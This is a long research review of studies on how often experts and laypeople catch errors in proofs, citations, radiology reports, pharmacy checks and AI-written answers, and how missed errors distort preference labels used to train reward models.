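| 1 | Let $n$ be a whole number with $n^2 = 3x$, where $x$ is a whole number. | Yes. This is what it means for $n^2$ to be a multiple of 3. |
| 2 | Then 3 divides $n^2$. | Yes, but it only repeats line 1. |
| 3 | Since $n^2 = 3x$, we have $n \times n = 3x$. | Yes. This writes out the square. |
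| 4 | Therefore 3 divides $n$. | Nothing in lines 1 to 3 shows this. |

Every statement in the table is true, including line 4, and the algebra is correct. The problem becomes clear if 3 is replaced with 4 throughout. The argument would then prove that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 4, so is $n$, which is false for $n = 2$. Line 4 must therefore depend on a property of 3 that 4 lacks, and that property is missing from the argument.

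The valid proof supplies what is missing. If $n$ is not a multiple of 3, it is one or two more than a multiple of 3. In the first case,

$$n^2 = (3k+1)^2 = 3(3k^2 + 2k) + 1$$

and in the second,

$$n^2 = (3k+2)^2 = 3(3k^2 + 4k + 1) + 1$$

Either way, $n^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it isn't a multiple of 3. Therefore, $n^2$ is a multiple of 3 only if $n$ is a multiple of 3.

Another of the students' arguments assumes that $n = 3m$ and shows that $n^2$ is then a multiple of 3. Its algebra is also correct, but it proves the converse of the theorem. Selden and Selden concluded that undergraduates tend to look at the surface of an argument, and both of these arguments look like proofs on the surface.

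The students' verdicts improved from 46% correct to 81% during the interviews. The interviewer taught them nothing, but had them reread the arguments and talk through them. The students were therefore able to catch at least some of the errors they had first missed by not reading closely enough. With only 32 verdicts, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Mathematicians have more ways to test a doubtful step. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians as they judged whether arguments were valid. They sometimes proved a step rigorously and sometimes accepted a less formal argument. They also tried examples, as in the replacement of 3 with 4 above. Examples can reveal an error, but a mathematician who relies on a few successful ones may miss it, because they don't prove that the step is right.

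Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students reading short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on the surface features of the arguments. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, presumably to work out why one line was supposed to follow from the other. Readers have to compare lines 3 and 4 in this way to find the flaw, because it is in the step between them.

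### Why mathematicians disagree about validity

Inglis and Alcock found that the mathematicians they tested sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid, even when the argument was short. Selden and Selden had believed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly on validity, but they had not tested any mathematicians.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, with applied mathematicians more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, which makes sense because finding a faulty step is stronger evidence about a proof than failing to find one.

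To check whether some mathematicians had overlooked a flaw, the researchers showed those who had accepted the argument a reason that others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, which suggests that they had different standards for a valid proof and had not just missed the alleged flaw.

A familiar shortcut in calculus shows what such a dispute can look like. For any power $k$ other than −1, and any positive $x$,

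$$\int_1^x t^k \, dt = \frac{x^{k+1} - 1}{k+1}$$

The formula doesn't work at $k = -1$, where it would divide by zero, but as $k$ approaches −1, the right-hand side approaches $\ln x$. The integral of $1/t$ from 1 to $x$ is in fact $\ln x$, but inferring this from the formula assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which isn't always true. For example, if a function equals $N$ between 0 and $1/N$ and zero elsewhere, the area under it is always 1. But as $N$ grows, the function's value at any fixed point eventually becomes zero, and a function that is zero everywhere has no area under it.

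In the calculus example, the assumption is correct, and an experienced mathematician can justify it in a line or two. One reader will say the author left out a routine detail, while another will say the argument isn't a proof without that detail because it was the only difficult part. They agree about the mathematics but disagree about how much a reader should have to fill in.

The same dispute could arise over the argument about multiples of 3. Since 3 is prime, line 4 follows immediately from the well-known theorem that a prime number that divides a product also divides at least one of the numbers multiplied together. A professional writing for colleagues could reasonably leave the theorem unmentioned, but when a student leaves it out, the person marking the work has to guess whether the student knows it is needed.

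Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

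If an auditor deletes a justification from a proof, a competent mathematician may still accept the proof, and the auditor may count this as a miss. Planting a false step and keeping a counterexample as evidence is safer. For example, if a proof claims that 4 divides $n$ whenever it divides $n^2$, then $n = 2$ shows that the claim is false, whatever the reader's standards, because 4 divides $2^2$ but not 2.

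### Invented references that passed review

Checking that a reference exists is much easier than checking that a proof is valid, yet reviewers at AI conferences have let many invented references through. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had checked from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Several reviewers would normally have read each of those papers before the conference accepted it.

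*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined the papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and most of those papers were from 2025.

As far as anyone can tell, nobody planted these errors. Like Charlotin's count of court cases, the numbers are not catch rates. His count leaves out invented citations that nobody caught, while a list drawn from accepted papers leaves out any invented references that reviewers did catch.

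Submissions to ICLR are more useful, because the conference publishes the reviews alongside the papers. In December 2025 GPTZero reported more than 50 invented references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and said that most of the three to five reviewers of each paper had missed them. As with court filings, a researcher could get a proper catch rate by checking a random sample, using the published reviews to see which false references anyone had noticed. A person would have to confirm each apparent invention, because some would be real papers cited with a garbled title or the wrong authors.

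Reviewers have understandable reasons for not checking references. If looking up each one takes a minute, checking a paper with 50 references takes most of an hour, about half the time BMJ reviewers spent on a whole review. Alharbi notes that ICLR 2026 received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews. Reviewers may also think that references don't matter much. The NeurIPS organisers similarly said that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

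That is true of a paper whose own experiments support its claims, but less true of an AI answer, where the reference may be the only reason to believe the claim. Software can look up the references before a rater sees the answer, as it can with court cases.

### What scientists notice in AI answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged an AI system's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves, so no other reader would be better placed to notice a mistake.

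The researchers first worked with three experienced scientists to describe what was wrong with the answers. From 68 questions and answers, they drew up a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories, such as invented technical terms, false citations and failures to combine several documents correctly.

One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. The AI reported that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. A developer of AI models who read the answer noted only that it lacked detail. The scientist saw a problem that an outsider could hardly have known about. The answer left out the main initial test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons, and so misrepresented the order of events.

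Ten other scientists then judged answers about their own papers, first unaided and then with the list. Unaided, they noticed wrong or incomplete answers. With the list, they also caught problems they had missed, especially subtle fabrications and citation errors. Knowing the research well apparently did little to make them check the citations. A scientist can recognise a wrong result from memory, but usually has to look up a citation to notice that it points to the wrong paper.

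The list may deserve less credit than this suggests, because the scientists had already done the task once before they used it, and Selden and Selden's students improved a great deal just by rereading. The study also had no clean controls and no full count of the errors in the answers, so its data can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate or a catch rate, with or without the list. An experiment could measure both rates by planting known errors in some of the answers and giving half of the scientists the list from the start.

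## Do experts catch more errors than laypeople?

Experts usually catch more errors than people with less training, but their advantage ranges from very large to almost none. Among eight people who searched the same radiology reports, the radiologists caught about twice as many errors as the readers who weren't doctors. Pharmacists and pharmacy technicians who checked the same 10,608 syringes missed about the same number of errors.

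The kind of error probably explains much of this difference. Some errors are *visible on the page*, meaning a reader can find them by comparing two things in plain sight, as the nurses did with the vial and the prescription. Others, such as the tenfold paracetamol overdose, *need outside knowledge* to detect. If this explanation is right, training should matter a lot for errors that need outside knowledge and very little for errors visible on the page.

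Testing this takes studies in which people with different training checked the same material, and there are few of them.

### Doctors and nonphysicians reading the same reports

*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined natural errors rather than planted ones, using reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had written during ordinary work and that were later corrected. A junior radiologist marked the errors, AI models suggested others, and a senior radiologist made the final decision on each.

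Eight people then read 100 reports containing 120 errors, along with 100 clean reports. Two were senior radiologists, two were junior radiologists, two were doctors from other specialties, and two were not doctors. The table pools the two readers in each group. (The rates for each type of error come from the readers' individual results, since some of the published group averages are a few points off.)

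| | Number | Senior radiologists | Junior radiologists | Other doctors | Nonphysicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 32 | 73% | 72% | 63% | 19% |
| Additions | 19 | 71% | 84% | 55% | 32% |
| Semantic errors | 27 | 74% | 83% | 61% | 48% |
| Location discrepancies | 29 | 93% | 88% | 88% | 48% |
| Other errors | 13 | 73% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| **All errors** | 120 | 78% | 80% | 66% | 38% |
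| **False alarms on clean reports** | 100 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 17% |

The groups did not overlap, though two of them had only two readers each. Each radiologist caught between 76% and 82% of the errors, the other doctors caught 65% and 67%, and the nonphysicians caught 46% and 30%. If training made no difference, the groups would line up in this order by chance only once in 420 times, because there are 420 ways to divide eight ranked readers into groups of four, two and two. The sizes of the gaps are much less certain, because the two nonphysicians differed from each other by 16 percentage points, more than the 13 points between the radiologists and the other doctors.

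The nonphysicians caught half as many errors as the radiologists and raised far more false alarms, so reluctance to flag errors does not explain the gap, and no change in their threshold would have closed it. Haste is also a poor explanation, at least for the slower of the two nonphysicians, who spent 3.6 hours on the 200 reports, or more than a minute on each.

General medical training seems to have mattered more than training in radiology. The nonphysicians scored 41 points below the radiologists and 28 points below doctors who were not radiologists. A developer who can't find enough radiologists might therefore do better to hire other doctors than laypeople, at least for checking written reports.

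### Which errors the nonphysicians missed

The nonphysicians did worst on omissions, catching about a fifth of them. That fits the explanation, since nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

Location discrepancies fit the pattern less well, because they are usually visible on the page. The doctors from other specialties caught as many of them as the junior radiologists did, but the two nonphysicians caught only about half on average, one 72% and the other 24%.

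Vocabulary may explain the shortfall. Suppose a report describes a nodule in the lingula and then recommends a follow-up scan of the nodule in the right lung. The lingula is part of the left lung, so any doctor can see the contradiction, but a reader who doesn't know the word can't. Most medical and legal texts contain many words that laypeople don't know, and readers can't see an error when they don't understand the words it depends on.

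Zhou and colleagues also separated errors that could change a report's meaning and mislead a clinician from errors that could not. The readers' individual results give these catch rates:

| | Errors that could mislead a clinician (85) | Minor errors (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79% | 77% |
| Other doctors | 71% | 54% |
| Nonphysicians | 32% | 51% |

(The article's own table labels the nonphysicians as nonradiologists, but the figures match the other results only if they belong to the nonphysicians.)

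The nonphysicians caught almost as many minor errors as the doctors from other specialties, but fewer than half as many of the errors that could mislead a clinician. A single catch rate for all errors therefore understates what a developer loses by replacing doctors with laypeople, because the errors laypeople catch tend to be the least harmful.

### What the Chinese reports leave out

The reports had correction records, so somebody at the hospital had already noticed most of these errors. That person was presumably a radiologist, so the collection contains more of the errors that radiologists tend to notice, which could exaggerate their advantage over other people.

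Another of the researchers' choices creates a bias in the opposite direction. They excluded reports in which someone had revised a mistaken diagnosis, and those in which confirming the error required another look at the scan. A radiologist's knowledge would probably have helped most with those errors. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model that is now well behind the best ones, caught 83% of the 120 errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the clean reports. It also caught 94% of the 148 errors planted in a set of 100 English reports. The two sets differ in language and in their mix of errors, so these results don't show whether planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones.

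Partly correcting for the mix of error types removes about a third of the gap. Omissions, which DeepSeek-R1 often missed, made up 27% of the errors in the Chinese reports and only 10% in the English ones. If the model had caught each type of error in the English reports at the same rate as in the Chinese reports, it would have caught 87% overall. Language, differences in how the hospitals write reports, and the way the errors were planted could each account for some of the rest.

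### Senior and junior experts

Seniority made no visible difference in Wenzhou. The junior radiologists caught 191 of a possible 240 errors between them, and the senior radiologists caught 187.

One careful reader may account for most of the senior radiologists' apparent advantage in the Cologne experiment. *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* reports that one of them caught 94.7% of the planted errors, while the senior average was 89.3%. If the six readers were evenly divided among the three ranks, the other senior radiologist caught 84%, only six errors more than the average for the junior ranks.

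Individual experts can differ far more than that. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into head CT reports. Human readers caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors, spending an average of 82 to 121 seconds on each report. According to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, a summary of the study, the readers were radiologists and neurologists, and the factual errors included wrong locations and measurements.

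GPT-4 caught 84% of errors of interpretation, and the same specialists did about as well. They were apparently better at noticing misreadings of the findings than wrong numbers. This may be because their training taught them to interpret findings but not to proofread, although the study had no laypeople to compare them with.

Experience doesn't clearly help nurses catch errors either. Among nurses working alone in the 2026 trial of double-checking, the less experienced ones caught more errors.

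These experiments mostly tested whether people could find mistakes in a text or in a drug's preparation, and a junior professional may already have all the knowledge this requires. The results therefore don't show that a resident's medical judgement is as good as a senior doctor's. Seniority could matter much more for a rare disease or a difficult choice of treatment, but nobody seems to have used planted errors to compare junior and senior doctors in those cases.

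### Pharmacists and technicians

Hospital pharmacies often put each patient's medicines in a *unit-dose cassette*, a tray of individually packaged doses, and a second person checks the tray before it goes to the ward. Pharmacists traditionally did this check, but technicians, who have much less training in how drugs work, can apparently do it about as well.

*Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) compared 29 pharmacists with 41 technicians (three of them pharmacy interns) at two hospitals in the Los Angeles area. The pharmacists' accuracy was 99.52% and the technicians' was 99.89%. But the researchers measured the pharmacists in an earlier phase, then trained the technicians and certified those who passed a series of audits. The study therefore compared ordinary pharmacists with technicians who had just practised this exact task.

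The accuracy figures are also not catch rates. If accuracy means the share of doses that are right after checking, $e$ is the share of doses that were wrong beforehand and $c$ is the catch rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e\,(1 - c)$$

If 5% of the doses were wrong before checking, the pharmacists' accuracy would mean that they caught 90% of the errors, and the technicians' that they caught 98%. If only 0.5% were wrong, the same accuracy figures would mean catch rates of 4% and 78%. Someone who approved every tray without opening it would also be more than 99% accurate if fewer than 1% of the doses were wrong.

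A Minnesota study from 1995 and 1996 is smaller in scope but easier to interpret, because pharmacists and technicians checked the same syringes, which other technicians had prepared. *Technicians checking technicians* reports that both groups found the same 69 errors, while the technicians missed 17 and the pharmacists missed 14. If each group found all the errors the other missed, there were 100 known errors, of which the technicians caught 83% and the pharmacists 86%. These rates are approximate because the published counts don't quite add up, and probably too high because nobody counted errors that both groups missed.

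The technicians also reported 70 syringes that were within the permitted limits, while the pharmacists seem to have reported very few. In Wenzhou, too, the readers with less training raised more false alarms. Part of expertise is knowing which deviations don't matter. A false alarm in a pharmacy means someone spends a minute rechecking a syringe, but in preference labelling it can make the reward model penalise a correct answer.

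These were natural errors, but pharmacies also use planted ones to test their checkers. At Riverview Hospital in British Columbia, technicians had to check the cassettes for six wards, each containing three or four planted errors, before they could check trays on their own. *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program* (Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet, 1995) reports that all seven technicians who took the test passed. The pass mark allowed about two mistakes per 1,200 strips of medication. Pharmacists did not take the test, so the results can't show whether they or the technicians were better at catching planted errors.

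In later everyday work at Riverview, the wards reported about 1.5 errors per 10,000 strips that pharmacists had checked and 1.8 per 10,000 that technicians had checked, a difference that chance could easily explain. The wards may not have reported every error, and the two groups checked different trays. Both groups tended to miss tablets of the wrong strength, which accounted for more than 60% of all the errors that got through.

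### Why checking a tray needs little pharmacology

One Riverview order was for 300 mg of chlorpromazine, a psychiatric drug, three times a day for eight days. The tray should contain 24 tablets of 100 mg and 24 of 200 mg. To check it, a technician reads the labels, compares them with the order and counts the tablets. The technician doesn't need to know what chlorpromazine treats or whether 300 mg is a sensible dose.

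The hospital's list of errors includes the wrong drug, the wrong strength, empty packets, two doses in one packet and too few tablets for the week. A careful person can find all of these by comparing the tray with the order.

If the doctor had ordered 3,000 mg by mistake, a technician who did the comparison perfectly would still approve the tray, just as most nurses in the sepsis simulation passed the wrong dose. The technicians' good results therefore don't show whether they would catch an error in the prescription.

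James, Davies and Kinchin (2010) found in *Understanding vs. competency* that student and staff pharmacists could both detect mistakes in dispensed medicines, although both groups had only a superficial understanding of the dispensing process. Neither group could identify the underlying causes of errors.

California's pharmacy board acted on this kind of evidence. Drug Topics' *California accepts 'tech-check-tech' in hospitals* reports that the board voted to let technicians check cassettes that other technicians had filled, partly because pharmacists can prevent more errors and deaths on the wards. An AI developer could divide the work similarly. Trained checkers without a medical degree could compare an answer's quotations and figures with its sources, and doctors, whose time is more expensive, could judge whether the advice is right.

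### Experts outside their own field

Experts may catch more errors than laypeople simply because they are more careful or more used to difficult texts. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, controlled for this by testing graduate students in biology and history on questions from both subjects, so that each student was an expert on some questions and close to a layperson on the others.

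Some of the questions contained a planted error. One was which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in, when they were searching for gold. A biology example, given in The Conversation, was how many atoms of oxygen there are in water besides its "two atoms of helium". The biologists were less likely than the historians to try to answer the flawed biology questions, and the historians did better on the history questions. Knowledge of the subject must have helped, because general carefulness can't explain why each group did better in its own subject.

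Catching these errors requires outside knowledge, but the students still missed some in their own fields, even when the researchers bolded and underlined them. A biologist who overlooks the helium knows that water contains hydrogen. Cantor and Marsh attribute such misses to mental shortcuts. People often judge whether a statement seems right without retrieving the relevant fact, and "helium" is close enough to "hydrogen" to pass.

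The opioid simulation in Lausanne shows how specific the useful knowledge can be. *Opioid Room of Horrors* gives separate results for 24 pairs of doctors and 62 pairs of nurses or healthcare assistants, who all faced the same errors and hazards:

| | Doctors | Nurses and assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the documented allergy | 75% | 47% |
| Noticed that the drug had expired | 46% | 69% |
| Used the correct syringe | 33% | 77% |
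| All four planted errors, average | 55% | 59% |

Doctors did not catch more errors than nurses overall, despite their longer education. The nurses' largest advantage was in the choice of syringe. The hospital uses violet syringes for medicines given by mouth and transparent ones for injections, but the prescription doesn't mention this. The nurses knew it because they prepare drugs every day. Anyone could have read the expiry date, so the nurses' advantage there was probably due to habit.

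Training in method may have helped both the scientifically trained judges and the mathematicians by directing their attention to something the text did not prompt them to question.

### Laypeople judging medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether laypeople could tell good medical answers from bad ones, in three experiments with about 100 people each. It used 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, with answers from the doctors and from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The errors were GPT-3's own, so this was not a planted-error audit.

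One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a build-up of air under the skin. The doctor said it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee. A layperson has no obvious reason to distrust GPT-3's answer, which is cautious, easy to understand and free of contradictions.

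In the second experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

The participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The AI's averages were slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* warns that people were ready to follow potentially harmful advice. The participants were hardly more willing to follow that advice than a doctor's.

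The wording may have favoured the AI. Participants found even its low-accuracy answers easier to understand than the doctors', which were often hurried and full of typing errors. Comparing the two kinds of AI answer is therefore a better test of whether laypeople notice inaccuracy. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. If they had compared one answer of each kind, they would have preferred the more accurate one about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

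That estimate depends on the physicians' labels, which are open to question. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so it could get that label even if no physician was sure that anything in it was wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them also rated the HealthTap doctors' answers, and they scored the AI's answers significantly lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know who had written each answer, rated the two sets about equally accurate.

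Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label implied, in which case the participants were right to accept them. Shekar and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the physicians would have missed, because the physicians' own verdicts defined which answers were inaccurate. Planting the errors would have allowed both groups to be judged by the same standard.

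## How much does a planted error lower the rating an answer gets?

A planted error lowers an answer's rating only if the rater notices it and then counts it against the answer. A doctor may overlook a planted paracetamol overdose, or may notice it and still prefer that answer because the rest is more helpful. A doctor who overlooks the overdose may also choose the answer without the error because it reads better. The preference label shows which answer the doctor chose, but not whether the doctor noticed the overdose.

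In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters compared answers by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with answers by the doctors who had written the cases, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior raters, chose AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. The consultants may have noticed errors that the residents missed, given more weight to errors that both groups noticed, or just preferred the way a colleague writes. Nobody had planted errors in the answers, so the labels can't show which explanation is right.

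### The chance that a label favours the sound answer

A simple formula separates the two steps. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a rater compares a sound answer with one that contains a planted error. Let $c$ be the catch rate, $a$ the chance that a rater who catches the error prefers the sound answer, and $b$ the same chance for a rater who misses it. The chance that the label favours the sound answer is

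$$P = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

For $c$, take 0.33, the catch rate of the emergency medicine reviewers. For $a$, 0.95 seems reasonable. In the votes that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, clinicians who had scored one answer higher for accuracy chose that answer about 97% of the time. (Some may have adjusted their scores to fit a choice they had already made, so the true figure could be lower.)

$b$ depends on how the two answers differ apart from the error. It is 0.5 if they are equally well written, and might be 0.35 if the flawed answer is better written.

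| Catch rate | Equally well written ($b = 0.5$) | Flawed answer better written ($b = 0.35$) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 65% | 55% |
| 80% | 86% | 83% |

If the flawed answer is better written, the sound answer's share of raters' choices falls by ten percentage points when raters catch a third of the errors, but by only three points when they catch 80%, because fewer raters choose on style.

The formula also shows why a developer can't tell from the labels alone how many errors the raters caught. If 65% of labels favour the sound answer, the raters may have caught 33% of the errors and nearly always penalised the ones they caught. They may equally have caught 80% and preferred the sound answer only 69% of the time when they did. In the first case the developer needs raters who check more carefully, and in the second it needs to tell raters how much accuracy matters.

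In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured $P$ directly. They generated pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair. Three annotators without special expertise called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the sound answer in 76.8% of the rest. If a tie counts as half a vote for each answer, $P$ was about 72%. With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5$, that would mean the annotators caught an error in about half of the pairs.

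GPT-4o rated the same pairs and chose the sound answer 63% of the time when simply asked which answer was better, and 78% of the time when a longer prompt had it write its own answer first.

### Factual errors compared with length and grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025; first released in 2023) compared the penalty for factual errors with the penalty for other faults. The researchers had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some had factual errors and some had spelling or grammar errors. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited any that didn't match the intended kind.

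Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. For example, one answer advised meditating with a professional called John Zen. Major errors were false facts or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers judge 5,280 comparisons and recruited 20 people they called experts to judge 200 of them. These people held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had attended two tutorials on the task. They were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, which the researchers had chosen because anyone could understand them. The results therefore apply more to educated, instructed readers than to specialists such as cardiologists.

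The researchers turned the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A higher rating means raters preferred that version more often.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | "Experts" | GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
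| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling errors, long | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical errors, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of comparisons that the higher-rated version wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For the educated raters, a correct long answer would beat one with a single minor error 54% of the time, one with three minor errors (invented details) 69%, and one with three major errors (bad advice) 83%. For the crowdworkers, the figures are 52%, 58% and 59%, so they barely distinguished three minor errors from three major ones.

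Wu and Aji conclude that raters favour answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. That describes the crowdworkers fairly well, since they ranked even long answers with several major errors above short correct ones. The educated raters ranked a long answer above a short correct one only when the long answer had a single minor error. They ranked answers with several minor errors level with short correct answers and below ungrammatical answers, and those with several major errors far below both.

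Length still mattered a great deal to educated raters. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 133 points, about as much as several minor factual errors did. An educated rater shown both versions would prefer the short one only 32% of the time. The value of 0.35 for $b$ is therefore realistic if the flawed answer is the longer one.

These ratings are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of the 200 comparisons, so chance could easily move a rating by 50 points. The measured penalty for one minor error was 25 points, but the true penalty could be zero or several times larger. Some minor errors also deserved almost no penalty. For example, an invented name does little harm to a reader who wants to meditate.

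Length affected accuracy ratings even when raters judged accuracy separately. Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language one by one. For accuracy, the educated raters placed the short correct answers 140 points below the long correct ones, and also below the long answers with a minor error.

### Errors in confident answers

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more natural errors when an answer sounded assertive. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error for each tone the researchers asked the AI models to use.

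| Tone of the answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every answer the crowdworkers marked as containing an error really had one, they caught a little over half of the flawed answers with a cautious tone, a fifth of those with an ordinary tone and a tenth of those with an assertive tone. They had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only about 60 answers for each tone.

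Raters also gave assertive answers higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tone raised the scores or better answers just sounded more assertive. If the tone raised them, it would reduce both $c$ and $b$, because raters would miss more errors and like the flawed answer more.

The size of the penalty is harder to judge. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But the people who gave these scores had not searched for errors, so many presumably didn't know the errors were there. A second set of scores came from people who had just checked each answer for specific faults, and their scores corresponded more closely to the faults. A developer could likewise ask raters to list errors before they choose an answer.

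Both experiments used AI models and raters from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated either one with professionals rating AI answers in their own field.

### How professionals rate wrong advice

The closest experiment with professionals concerns advice on chest X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight X-rays each, along with advice consisting of suggested findings and a diagnosis. The advice was wrong for two of the eight, chosen at random for each doctor. The doctors rated the advice from 1 to 7 and then gave their own diagnosis.

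Wrong advice lowered the rating by about 1.0 point among radiologists and 0.4 among the other doctors. The researchers decided at random which advice was wrong, so the errors must have caused the drop.

The diagnoses give an idea of how much of this came from catching errors and how much from penalising them. Each radiologist was given two wrong diagnoses as advice. 28% rejected both and 28% rejected neither, so the remaining 44% must have rejected one. Overall, radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice. The same calculation gives 38% for the other doctors.

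If only the doctors who rejected the advice marked it down, the radiologists among them took off about 2.0 points and the non-radiologists about 1.1. On that assumption, non-radiologists noticed fewer errors and also took off less for each one they noticed. These figures are rough because some doctors may have doubted the advice but followed it anyway. Two of the four questions behind the rating also asked about the source in general, such as whether the doctor would consult it again, and one wrong diagnosis might not change those answers much.

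Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to errors. Half the doctors read that the advice came from an AI system, and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists among them rated the advice about half a point lower when it was attributed to AI, but they were just as likely to follow it.

In a more recent study, *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims from AI-written reports on questions the researchers had proposed in their own fields. The checkers knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing. Four fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, and the checkers judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. This means they caught at least 51% of the planted errors, and more if they wrongly rejected any sound claims.

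With $c = 0.51$ and the same values of $a$ and $b$ as before, 73% of labels would favour the sound answer, or 66% if the flawed one were better written. The checkers' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed AI systems' verdicts and the evidence for them. Some of that improvement may have come from rechecking the claims.

### Do reviewers reject a paper because of the errors they find?

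In the study by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended accepting the emergency medicine paper had caught 17.3% of its ten major errors, compared with 39.1% for those who recommended rejecting it.

This association doesn't show that catching an error led anyone to reject the paper. Every reviewer read the same flawed paper, so the experiment can't show what they would have recommended without the errors. Strict reviewers may both report more errors and reject more papers. Reviewers who disliked the paper from the start may also have looked harder for faults, or written down more of them to justify their verdict.

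Hosking and colleagues found evidence that a poor impression of an answer can lead raters to report errors in it. When they showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question, the crowdworkers also marked these answers as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

In Baxt's study, the reviewers who recommended acceptance had caught an average of 1.7 major errors each, so at least some of them noticed a major error and recommended the paper anyway.

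A study's topic can affect both whether reviewers notice its flaws and how they rate it. Wilson, DePaulo and colleagues (*Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, 1993) gave medical school staff and research psychologists short descriptions of flawed studies, changing only the importance of the topic, for example from heartburn to heart disease. The scientists overlooked more flaws and were more willing to publish when the topic was more important.

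*Biases in research evaluation* considers three possible reasons for such leniency. Reviewers may miss the flaw, or assume that work on an important topic is good work. They may also notice the flaw and accept it because they would rather publish a mistaken study than reject a real discovery. A cardiologist could make the same kind of choice about an AI answer that has one wrong number but recommends the right treatment.

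### What a reward model learns from such labels

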